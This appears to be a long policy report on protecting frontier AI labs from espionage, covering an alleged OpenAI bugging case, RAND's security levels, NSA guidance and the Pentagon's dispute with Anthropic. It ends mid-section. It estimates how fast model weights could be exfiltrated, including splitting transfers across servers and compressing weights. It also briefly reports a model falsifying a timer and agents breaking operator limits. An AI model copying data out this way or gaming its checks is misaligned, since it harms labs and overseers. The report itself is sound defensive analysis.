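OpenAI found the device, traced it to Alfozan partly with its own AI models, called the FBI and fired him, according to a company statement quoted in Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, nine days after the discovery. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) includes an image from Justice Department footage, described as showing Alfozan planting a device on 5 October. If that date is right, he was still at work after OpenAI had found a recorder, and the company or the FBI may have let him continue in order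 to collect evidence.

Clayton, the intelligence director, and Kash Patel, the FBI's director, both presented the arrest as a defence against foreign threats. The charge is only of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, and it would apply equally to an employee spying for a competitor or for himself. Prosecutors have since alleged, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026), that Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which his wife and infant son left the country in October.

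A magistrate judge nevertheless ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which draws on CNBC's report. They were due to ask a judge on 3 December to return him to custody. Alfozan has not stood trial, and his lawyer says he will fight the charge.

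Other disputes at AI labs have been between American companies. Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in August 2025, accusing him of taking confidential material about its Grok model. Li denies wrongdoing. xAI also sued OpenAI, which had offered Li a job, accusing it of encouraging xAI staff to steal secrets. OpenAI replied that Li never worked there and that it never acquired any xAI secrets, according to MyJoyOnline. In June 2026 a judge dismissed that suit for the second time and did not allow xAI to amend it. She reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Knowledge in an employee's head can leave a lab legally, and no counterintelligence programme prevents this, so a country that hires enough former staff may not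 need to steal.

In both the Ding and Alfozan cases, the company discovered the problem, and the FBI's main contribution came afterwards. This is weak evidence against the value of warnings, because a successful warning leaves no public case, as when an engineer reports a strange recruiter and stops replying. There is no good public measure of how many thefts the outreach has prevented.

### What suspicion costs a lab

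Frontier labs depend heavily on people born in China. MacroPolo, a former think tank at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

People of Chinese descent have reason to worry about a security campaign that concentrates on China. Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around the time the China Initiative ended. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought of leaving the country. The survey cannot show how many would have left anyway, and better funding in China was also drawing people back. Still, a researcher who returns to China because of unfair suspicion takes along years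 of knowledge, a kind of loss that counterintelligence is meant to prevent.

Judge Chhabria has shared some of this concern. He said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent and upheld the theft convictions.

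Defenders of the outreach reply that China's services target people with family in the country for recruitment, so those people are the most likely to be pressured and most need a warning. MI5's director, Ken McCallum, said at the Palo Alto meeting that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. Embarrassment could also stop companies from discussing the subject. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says that after he sent the board a memo about weak security, the personnel department told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI denies that it fired him for raising those concerns.

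Labs can avoid much of this conflict by basing controls on what employees can access instead of on their ancestry. If no employee can copy the weights alone and every large transfer needs a second person's approval, a lab has less need to guess who might be disloyal. The same controls protect employees under foreign pressure, who can truthfully say they can't deliver what is demanded of them. These controls do little to stop someone from hiding a recorder in a meeting room.

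The complaint that the advice is too general applies more to labs than to start-ups. A founder with ten staff may never have considered who owns an investor, so a short checklist helps. OpenAI already knows to appoint someone to run security. It needs to know which recruiter is a front or which supplier a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated, and officials can seldom publish that. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House has promised to give OpenAI, Anthropic and Google such intelligence about Chinese distillation of their models.

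### Fewer officers for the work

The government has increased its demands on counterintelligence while cutting or moving the people who do it. The August 2025 plan to halve ODNI's staff also closed its Foreign Malign Influence Center, which tracked foreign propaganda. The counterintelligence centre survived, but neither ODNI nor the FBI publishes how many people work on counterintelligence, so outsiders can't easily measure the loss. The centre's page for the Five Eyes guidance, ODNI's *Secure Innovation*, is now on an archive site, though that may only reflect a redesign.

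The larger change at the FBI was that many agents moved to immigration enforcement. Figures that Senator Warner published in October 2025 showed nearly a quarter of the Bureau's agents working on it, and more than 40 percent in its largest field offices. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi had disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and told prosecutors to bring criminal charges against unregistered foreign agents only when the conduct resembled traditional espionage. The task force dealt mainly with propaganda and elections, so its closure matters little to AI labs. The instruction on charges could matter more, because a foreign government may use an employee to gather gossip and contacts without asking them to steal files.

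After the Alfozan arrest, Patel said the Bureau treats protecting American AI as one of its highest counterintelligence priorities. The arrest came nine days after the discovery, which is fast. A famous company that finds a hidden recorder in its boardroom will probably get a similar response even when agents are scarce. Shortages are more likely to affect slow work that may never lead to an arrest, such as following a suspected intelligence officer for a year or visiting the small firms that supply a lab with software and cleaners. Those firms have the least security, and some of their staff can enter the lab's buildings.

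## 2023 to 2025: model weights become a target and the NSA opens its AI Security Center

OpenAI called the FBI after its staff found a recorder in a conference room in 2026, but it had handled an earlier intrusion more quietly. Early in 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its AI. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a meeting that April and informed the board, but they did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners.

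OpenAI's executives did not tell the FBI about the breach, Fortune (2024) reported, and they did not think the hacker worked for a foreign government. They may have been right, but a foreign service can easily pass for a lone hacker, and the FBI could have compared the intruder's traces with those of services it already knew. The breach prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board about weak security. The public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from the New York Times.

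### RAND's five security levels

Labs at the time had no common way to describe which attackers they could stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, offered one. It draws on interviews with 32 people, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Most had already worked in a real attack on some computer system. A few were included because most of the experts who commented thought them likely soon, or because several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

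The 38 methods fall into nine groups:

- exploiting flaws in software to run the attacker's own code
- stealing or guessing passwords
- breaking the system that checks who may log in
- going around that system, for example by finding a less protected copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation
- wiretaps, leaked radio signals and ways into networks that have no outside connection
- physical entry, from a planted device to an armed break-in
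- compromising a supplier
- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees

Some of these methods are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The researchers then asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each method was to work for five types of attacker against a technology company with ordinary security. Eight methods were probably beyond everyone except well-resourced state services and similarly capable attackers.

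The researchers defined one security level for each type of attacker. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Two-step login; access only to what a job requires; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; physical security keys for sensitive work; compulsory outside reviews |
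| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval from more than one person for sensitive access; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; break-in tests by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; chips that keep the weights encrypted during use; vetting of investors |
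| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a network with no outside connection; supervision of everyone who enters; protection equal to that for top secret files |

A lab also needs two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that a thief who defeats one still faces another.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state service. Some insisted that a lab cannot secure its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people at most, while others called that unnecessary or impossible. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses. RAND suspected the scores understate the strongest attackers, because government specialists said the vast majority of the top-level state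 attacks they knew of had never become public.

The study concluded that no organisation could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. It also concluded that no lab could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. Some of the missing measures might take five years to develop.

### Copying two terabytes

If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, a thief inside the lab's network who can send data out at 100 megabits a second needs about 44 hours to copy them. At 10 gigabits a second, a speed that data centres commonly offer, the copy takes about 27 minutes, and the thief may finish before anyone reads the alarm. If the lab caps outgoing traffic at 1 megabit a second, the copy takes about 185 days.

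A server that produces text can work under that cap, because text takes up little space. At 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second and about four bytes each, it sends out only 0.32 megabits a second. The cap would be too low for a model that produces video. A popular chatbot also runs on many servers, so the lab would need to cap their total output too. Otherwise, a thief who controlled 1,000 servers, each with its own copy of the weights, could have each one send a different thousandth of the file and copy all of it in about four and a half hours.

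Thieves can also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, usually with a modest loss of quality. This can reduce it to a quarter of its size, which would cut the 44 hours to 11.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some found them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. At SL4 the limit has to be in the hardware, because an intruder who takes over a computer can change its software settings. Limiting the connection doesn't stop an employee from leaving with a disk, so at SL5 the rules must also prevent people with approved access from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

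### Where the labs stand

Labs do not usually announce a security level, so outsiders have to infer it from partial statements. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and early limits on outgoing data. It intended these controls to protect against criminals and ordinary insiders, which roughly corresponds to SL3, but not against the most sophisticated state attacks. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels to recommend protection for future models with dangerous abilities, but did not include the level the company had reached.

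*Security*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI put online, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4, but stressed that no lab had said so publicly. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter article, describes lab security teams that want stronger protection but try not to slow development. The SL5 Task Force is building prototypes in the hope of making SL5 a standard that companies can adopt.

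If those estimates are right, the leading labs can probably stop a criminal gang but not a determined effort by China's or Russia's best hackers. A lab's security level for weights is also a poor guide to how well it protects its ideas. The 2023 hacker took descriptions of OpenAI's technology but did not access its weights, and RAND's first study deliberately excluded such material.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) filled that gap with five matching levels for algorithmic secrets and a list of 44 ways to obtain them. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a rival that steals the methods could save years of work. The people consulted for the paper thought that even weak attackers could often succeed through careless or recruited employees.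 Its main remedy is compartments, so that each researcher knows only part of the design. At the top two levels, a lab would also need shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel. These measures would disrupt daily work more than guarding the weights does, because researchers have to talk to each other, while a file can be locked in one place.

### What a company can buy, and what takes a state

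A rich company can buy nearly everything it needs for SL3 and much of what it needs for SL4. Security keys, guards and monitoring software are commercially available, and private firms will test a client's defenses by trying to break in. Confidential computing, which uses chips that keep data encrypted while processing it, was not ready for full-scale use in mid-2024, but RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as the next step. A lab can also hire former intelligence officers, although their knowledge of foreign tools goes out of date.

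Current knowledge of those tools is harder to buy, because private firms cannot read a foreign intelligence service's messages. They usually learn of a new method when they find a victim, which may be years after the service first used it.

Hardware checks are difficult for a similar reason. A server contains components from many suppliers, and a foreign intelligence service could alter a part before delivery. A lab can take sample machines apart, but it cannot learn which factory a spy has entered. Equipment also gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is processing. The NSA runs a certification programme for shielded equipment and keeps the detailed emission limits secret.

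The third gap is testing by a team with a state's methods. A private team can imitate known state attacks, but an NSA team could use flaws that nobody else has found. It might be reluctant to, because the lab's monitoring would record the attack and might reveal the flaw. If the team held those flaws back, the lab would get a weaker test than it expected, perhaps without being told.

State help does not guarantee safety. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Even so, a lab that wants to withstand a top state intelligence service has few alternatives. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that Washington must treat the labs' security as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision.

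### The AI Security Center

In September 2023, NSA director General Paul Nakasone announced the AI Security Center, which brought the agency's scattered work on AI security into one office. MeriTalk describes the center's purpose as promoting the secure development and adoption of AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. Frontier labs therefore mattered to the center at first mainly because they supplied its customers.

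The AI Security Center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, through which the agency works with private companies. The Collaboration Center offers free security services to defence contractors. A lab with a defence contract could use them, but one that sold only to the public would have a weaker claim to them.

The NSA has put out six main sets of guidance on AI since the centre opened, most of them with other agencies:

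- *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) is for organisations that run a model somebody else built. It advises them to check that nobody has altered the model's files and to keep the weights in a tightly restricted part of the network. Risk and Resilience Hub notes that it builds on two earlier guides, whose main authors were British and Australian agencies.
- *AI Data Security* (May 2025) tells developers to record where their training data came from and to use digital signatures that reveal tampering, so that an attacker cannot quietly add harmful examples. SecureWorld's *AI and Data Security* (2025) lists the FBI, CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain as partners.
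- *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) is for operators of industrial machinery, such as power plants, and asks little of a lab.
- Guidance on the AI supply chain (March 2026) covers training data, models, software, hardware, infrastructure and outside services. According to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, any of these can introduce a weakness, so a lab has to check all of them.
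- *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (April 2026) advises organisations on the risks of AI agents, which take actions on their own. An Australian agency led the work, and NSA (2026) announced that it had joined.
- NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) asks labs to prepare for agents that break their operator's limits without instructions from anyone.

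The last of these is most clearly written for frontier labs. Its ten voluntary practices cover an incident from start to finish. A lab should set up technical controls and a trained response team, watch for unexpected activity, and test whether its monitoring works. If an agent breaks out, the lab should save the evidence, shut the activity down, and check its containment before letting agents run again. It should then inform the people affected, the government and the public.

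None of the six is a plan for protecting a frontier lab's weights from a top state service. Most of the advice corresponds to RAND's lower security levels, and labs could largely have worked it out for themselves. Public guidance has to leave out what only the NSA knows, since foreign services would read it too. The centre's special value to a lab would have to come from private briefings and tests, which outsiders cannot assess.

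The centre has since changed its name but not its stated mission. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 20 October the NSA was issuing press releases in the name of the Super Intelligence Security Center. The new term can mislead, because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, while the centre's guidance covers existing systems. Some agencies still wrote "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

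The NSA's reorganisation may matter more. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, is replacing the agency's directorates with five "mission centers", one of them for AI. The agency expected to begin in October 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*). The future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was unclear, according to Matishak (2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*). On 20 October the NSA still listed the renamed AI centre under the Collaboration Center (NSA, 2026). The agency has also taken on testing companies' new models, and its deputy director wants access to all of them, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

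### A presidential memorandum and a playbook

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. It made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top intelligence priority and directed agencies to give developers timely warnings about hacking and spying. It also directed ODNI and others to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and how a foreign state would most likely attack them.

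NSM-25 directed the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, to be the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing, and the NSA's centre to run classified tests of the models' hacking ability. President Trump replaced it in June 2026 with NSPM-11, which kept the aim of protecting the labs. Both documents are instructions to agencies, so neither required labs to improve their security.

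In June 2025 John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee on China, introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act with two colleagues. It would have required the NSA, through its AI centre, to write an "AI Security Playbook" covering the weak points of advanced data centres and AI developers, the secrets most worth stealing, and ways to detect and stop theft by states.

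The bill did not pass on its own, but in December 2025 Congress included a milder version in the intelligence provisions of the annual defence act. It directs the NSA's centre to develop guidance on protecting AI technology and its supply chain from theft and sabotage by hostile states. This gives the centre a clear duty towards the labs, which its founding mandate did not, but labs can still ignore the guidance. The act also directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for companies that supply it with AI.

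### Making a standard stick

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study, examined how the government might get labs to follow a standard. It compared seven American security programmes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew on interviews with experts. The programmes that worked had a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, companies left more gaps.

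They then described four options for AI:

- **A law.** Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, with inspections, government break-in tests and the power to suspend operations. The researchers rated this highest for security and compliance, but also the most costly for companies.
- **A condition of sale.** Only developers that met a standard could sell to federal agencies. This would miss any lab willing to give up federal business, and very strict rules might drive labs away.
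- **An industry certificate.** A consortium of companies would set the standard and hire outside auditors. Companies might take their own rules more seriously, but they would also be tempted to make them easy.
- **Voluntary cooperation.** The government would share intelligence, help write standards, and give labs more access to its break-in testing and staff vetting. This costs companies the least, and the researchers rated it lowest for security and compliance.

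The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. A programme that suits nuclear plants may not suit a lab that rewrites its software every day. Laws can also lapse, as when Congress let the main security programme for chemical plants expire in July 2023.

The first option would separate rule-making from testing, two jobs that the NSA might otherwise combine. Mitch and colleagues would put a new institute in the Commerce Department in charge of the rules, and it could use government testers without giving them authority over the companies. A lab might admit a weakness more readily to testers who could not punish it, though the institute would still need to learn the results. The current arrangement is closest to voluntary cooperation, though the Pentagon plans to set requirements for labs that want to sell to it.

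## 2025 to 2026: intelligence agencies as buyers of frontier AI

The NSA, the CIA and the military buy AI from the companies whose models they are supposed to help protect. A lab that sells to the government has more to lose from a dispute with it than a lab that only takes its advice. In 2026, the Pentagon tried to blacklist one of its suppliers over two limits in a contract.

### What the agencies buy

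Intelligence agencies keep most of their spending secret, so the published sums for AI agreements come mainly from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. Outsiders don't know how much of the work under those agreements is for intelligence.

| Company | What the government bought or used | When | Public sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection, for intelligence agencies | May 2024 | None |
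| Anthropic | Claude, for intelligence and defence agencies | From 2024 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Gov, a version for national security users | From March 2025 | None |
| OpenAI | Pentagon agreement to develop prototypes for military and office use | June 2025 | Up to $200 million |
| Anthropic | Pentagon agreement to build AI into the department's work | July 2025 | Up to $200 million over two years |
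| Google and xAI | Similar Pentagon agreements | July 2025 | Up to $200 million each |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview, which the NSA used to look for security flaws | By April 2026 | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6, through a service cleared for federal customers | Summer 2026 | None |

The CIA discloses even less. In 2023 it told Bloomberg that it was building a chatbot to help analysts search public information, but it did not name the model. It also manages a cloud contract for the intelligence community, which it awarded to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle in 2020.

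Anthropic adapted Claude considerably for these customers in a version called Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises court papers from Anthropic's later lawsuit, which show that Claude Gov's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive hacking. The public version of Claude can detect harmful requests and sometimes block them, while Claude Gov only records a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see.

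### Two limits

In autumn 2025 the Department of War discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction from the contract and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each ban. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and he argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The dispute over searching Section 702 messages for Americans' names gives his surveillance argument some support, because a model could read all of those messages, which an analyst could not do.

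The department argued that elected leaders and their commanders, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Officials also said they had come to doubt that Anthropic's software would keep working, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked the episode to the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, though Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

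On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If he refused, the department would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work. Or it might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

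Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "we are very close here".

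### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Section 3252 of the military code, which dates from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is worded more loosely and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its use. Congress required challenges under the 2018 act to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

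In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing. She also found that Section 3252 did not fit the facts and gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

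The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The majority thought that "manipulate" did not require a bad motive and that the label depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it has no back door or remote off switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. They thought Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

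Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 act as a law against deliberate, deceptive subversion, which does not include an open contractual limit. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, shares her worry and warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign spies into a way of coercing suppliers.

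Both rulings were in force in the autumn. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the wider boycott and most civilian agencies' orders to drop Claude are void. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

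Michael's memo had called Claude a "black box" that might hide biases or back doors. By the summer, the government had accepted in the California case that Claude posed no more risk of this kind than any other company's model, and it rested its case on trust in the supplier. Hidden faults, including misalignment, are a risk with any model because nobody can see everything that training put into its weights. A developer can also introduce a fault by accident, as OpenAI did when its o3 model learned to falsify a timer. The department treated a real problem with the technology as a question of one supplier's loyalty, but replacing Claude with a rival's model would not solve it.

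### The NSA keeps its access, then loses some

The military kept using Claude during the dispute. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports that the military relied heavily on the model to choose targets in Iran, using software from the defence contractor Palantir.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. It offered the model to about 40 organisations for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Twelve days later, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported, from two anonymous sources, that the NSA was using it. Reuters could not confirm this at the time, but later reporting did. By late summer, according to DiMolfetta, the New York Times had learned from current and former officials that the agency was using Mythos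 to test the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

In June Anthropic released two stronger models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An official told Axios that the administration had tried to persuade the company to hold them back. On 12 June the Commerce Department put the models under export controls, which made it illegal to give any foreign national access without a licence (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Breaking Defense reported that Amazon had told the government of a way around the safeguards that stop the public from using the models to hack. Anthropic said it could not exclude only foreigners, so it cut off access for everyone, including its American customers.

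Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts were among the users who lost the new model, though the agency may have kept earlier versions. Senator Mark Warner had said that month, after talking to the NSA's director, that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later said Warner had misunderstood an authorised test of internal networks. The testers had used the model under Project Glasswing, and the official said they no longer had it.

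The administration has since lifted the restrictions. A decision by another part of the government, not by Anthropic, took away a tool that the NSA was using to test its own defences. The episode did not involve the two disputed limits.

### NSPM-11 and the power to switch off a model

President Trump had signed a memorandum on this kind of dependence a week earlier, on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced President Biden's NSM-25 as the main policy on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. It directs them to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting adoption first.

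Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system on which military or intelligence missions depend, to disable or degrade it, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, as summarised by Fudan University, links the clause directly to the Anthropic dispute.

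The clause requires different things depending on where the model runs. If the weights are on the government's own computers, the lab may already be unable to interfere. Anthropic gave unchallenged evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a copy of Claude once the department has installed it. If the agency uses a service the lab hosts, the lab can always turn it off. The lab could still do so after promising not to, so the safest way to comply is to give the government its own copy. Each extra copy is another target for foreign intelligence services, and the lab cannot guard it.

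The clause is less clear about limits like Anthropic's. A written ban alone doesn't stop anyone from running the model. But the D.C. Circuit has interpreted the 2018 act to mean that a company can "deny" a product's function by declining to allow a use, and an official could read section 2(c) the same way. Training a model to refuse certain requests is closer to a capability to prevent use, though an agency that knows about the refusals and accepts the model has arguably approved them.

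The clause also limits what a lab can do when it finds a fault after delivery. If a lab discovered that a model sometimes hides its mistakes from users, it could withdraw the model from an ordinary customer the same day, but it would have to explain the fault to an intelligence agency and wait for permission to change anything. This restriction makes sense because an unannounced change during an operation could kill people. But it would leave the decision to officials who may understand the fault less well than the lab does and who need the tool that week.

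Section 3(b) directs the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. It also covers subcontractors. Agencies can terminate a contract for default, meaning that the supplier failed to perform and may owe damages, or for convenience, in which case the government normally pays for the work already done. The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern.

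An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days. The permitted reasons include urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence. It is odd that sharing threat intelligence is listed as an exception. If a lab receives warnings about foreign hackers under its contract, a dispute over how the agency uses its model could put those warnings at risk. However, a separate section encourages security partnerships with any willing company, whether or not it has a contract.

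### Can a customer also be a safety partner?

These events give some evidence on four ways in which buying AI could make the agencies worse partners on safety.

**A buyer who wants models sooner is reluctant to delay them.** The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that "we want access to all the models", and NSPM-11 directs agencies to close the gap between what the public can use and what their own staff can. Yet in June the administration asked Anthropic to delay its models and then forced it to, which hurt the NSA to some extent. Officials were apparently willing to delay a release when they feared that other people would misuse the model. An agency can want a model early for itself and late for everyone else. It is harder for a buyer to delay its own use of a model that might be unreliable, and the evidence there is less encouraging. Anthropic said Claude was not ready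 to kill without human control, and the department insisted on a contract that would allow this, although that does not prove it planned to use Claude that way.

**A buyer can punish a lab for its safeguards.** The two courts disagree about whether the department punished Anthropic for its speech or excluded it for refusing a term, but either way the company suffered for keeping its two limits. Henderson pointed out that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The intelligence agencies, however, do not seem to have driven the decision. The department's rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence before such a designation, but the recommendation that Hegseth approved relied on an analysis from the chief information officer, and the department admitted procedural errors in court. The NSA also went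 on using an Anthropic model. A lab that trusts the NSA's specialists can take some comfort from this, although they work for the Secretary.

**An agency that uses a model's hacking ability has an interest in preserving it.** The NSA is interested in Mythos partly because it may help the agency get into foreign networks. This raises the same conflict between using a flaw and disclosing it as EternalBlue, which exploited a Windows flaw that the agency kept secret for years. If a model found hundreds of such flaws, the agency would have to make that choice for each one. The agency's director also decides which models count as having strong hacking ability under Executive Order 14409. There is no public sign so far that the NSA has asked a lab to preserve or improve a model's hacking ability, and the agency also uses that ability defensively, to test American networks. A conflict would become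 visible if a lab wanted to train the ability out of a model, or to tell software makers about flaws that the agency would rather keep secret.

**A lab that depends on contracts is slower to criticise.** Anthropic is a counterexample, since it refused in public and then sued. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but it told the court that the wider measures would have cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, at least 20 times as much. Most of that loss would have come through customers that also do business with the military, so a lab with no defence contract would have been exposed too. The measures may have discouraged others from speaking out. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work at major AI companies said the measures would chill professional debate. According to the U.S. District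 Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised its concerns, though they may have agreed with him rather than been afraid to object.

### What a buyer can demand

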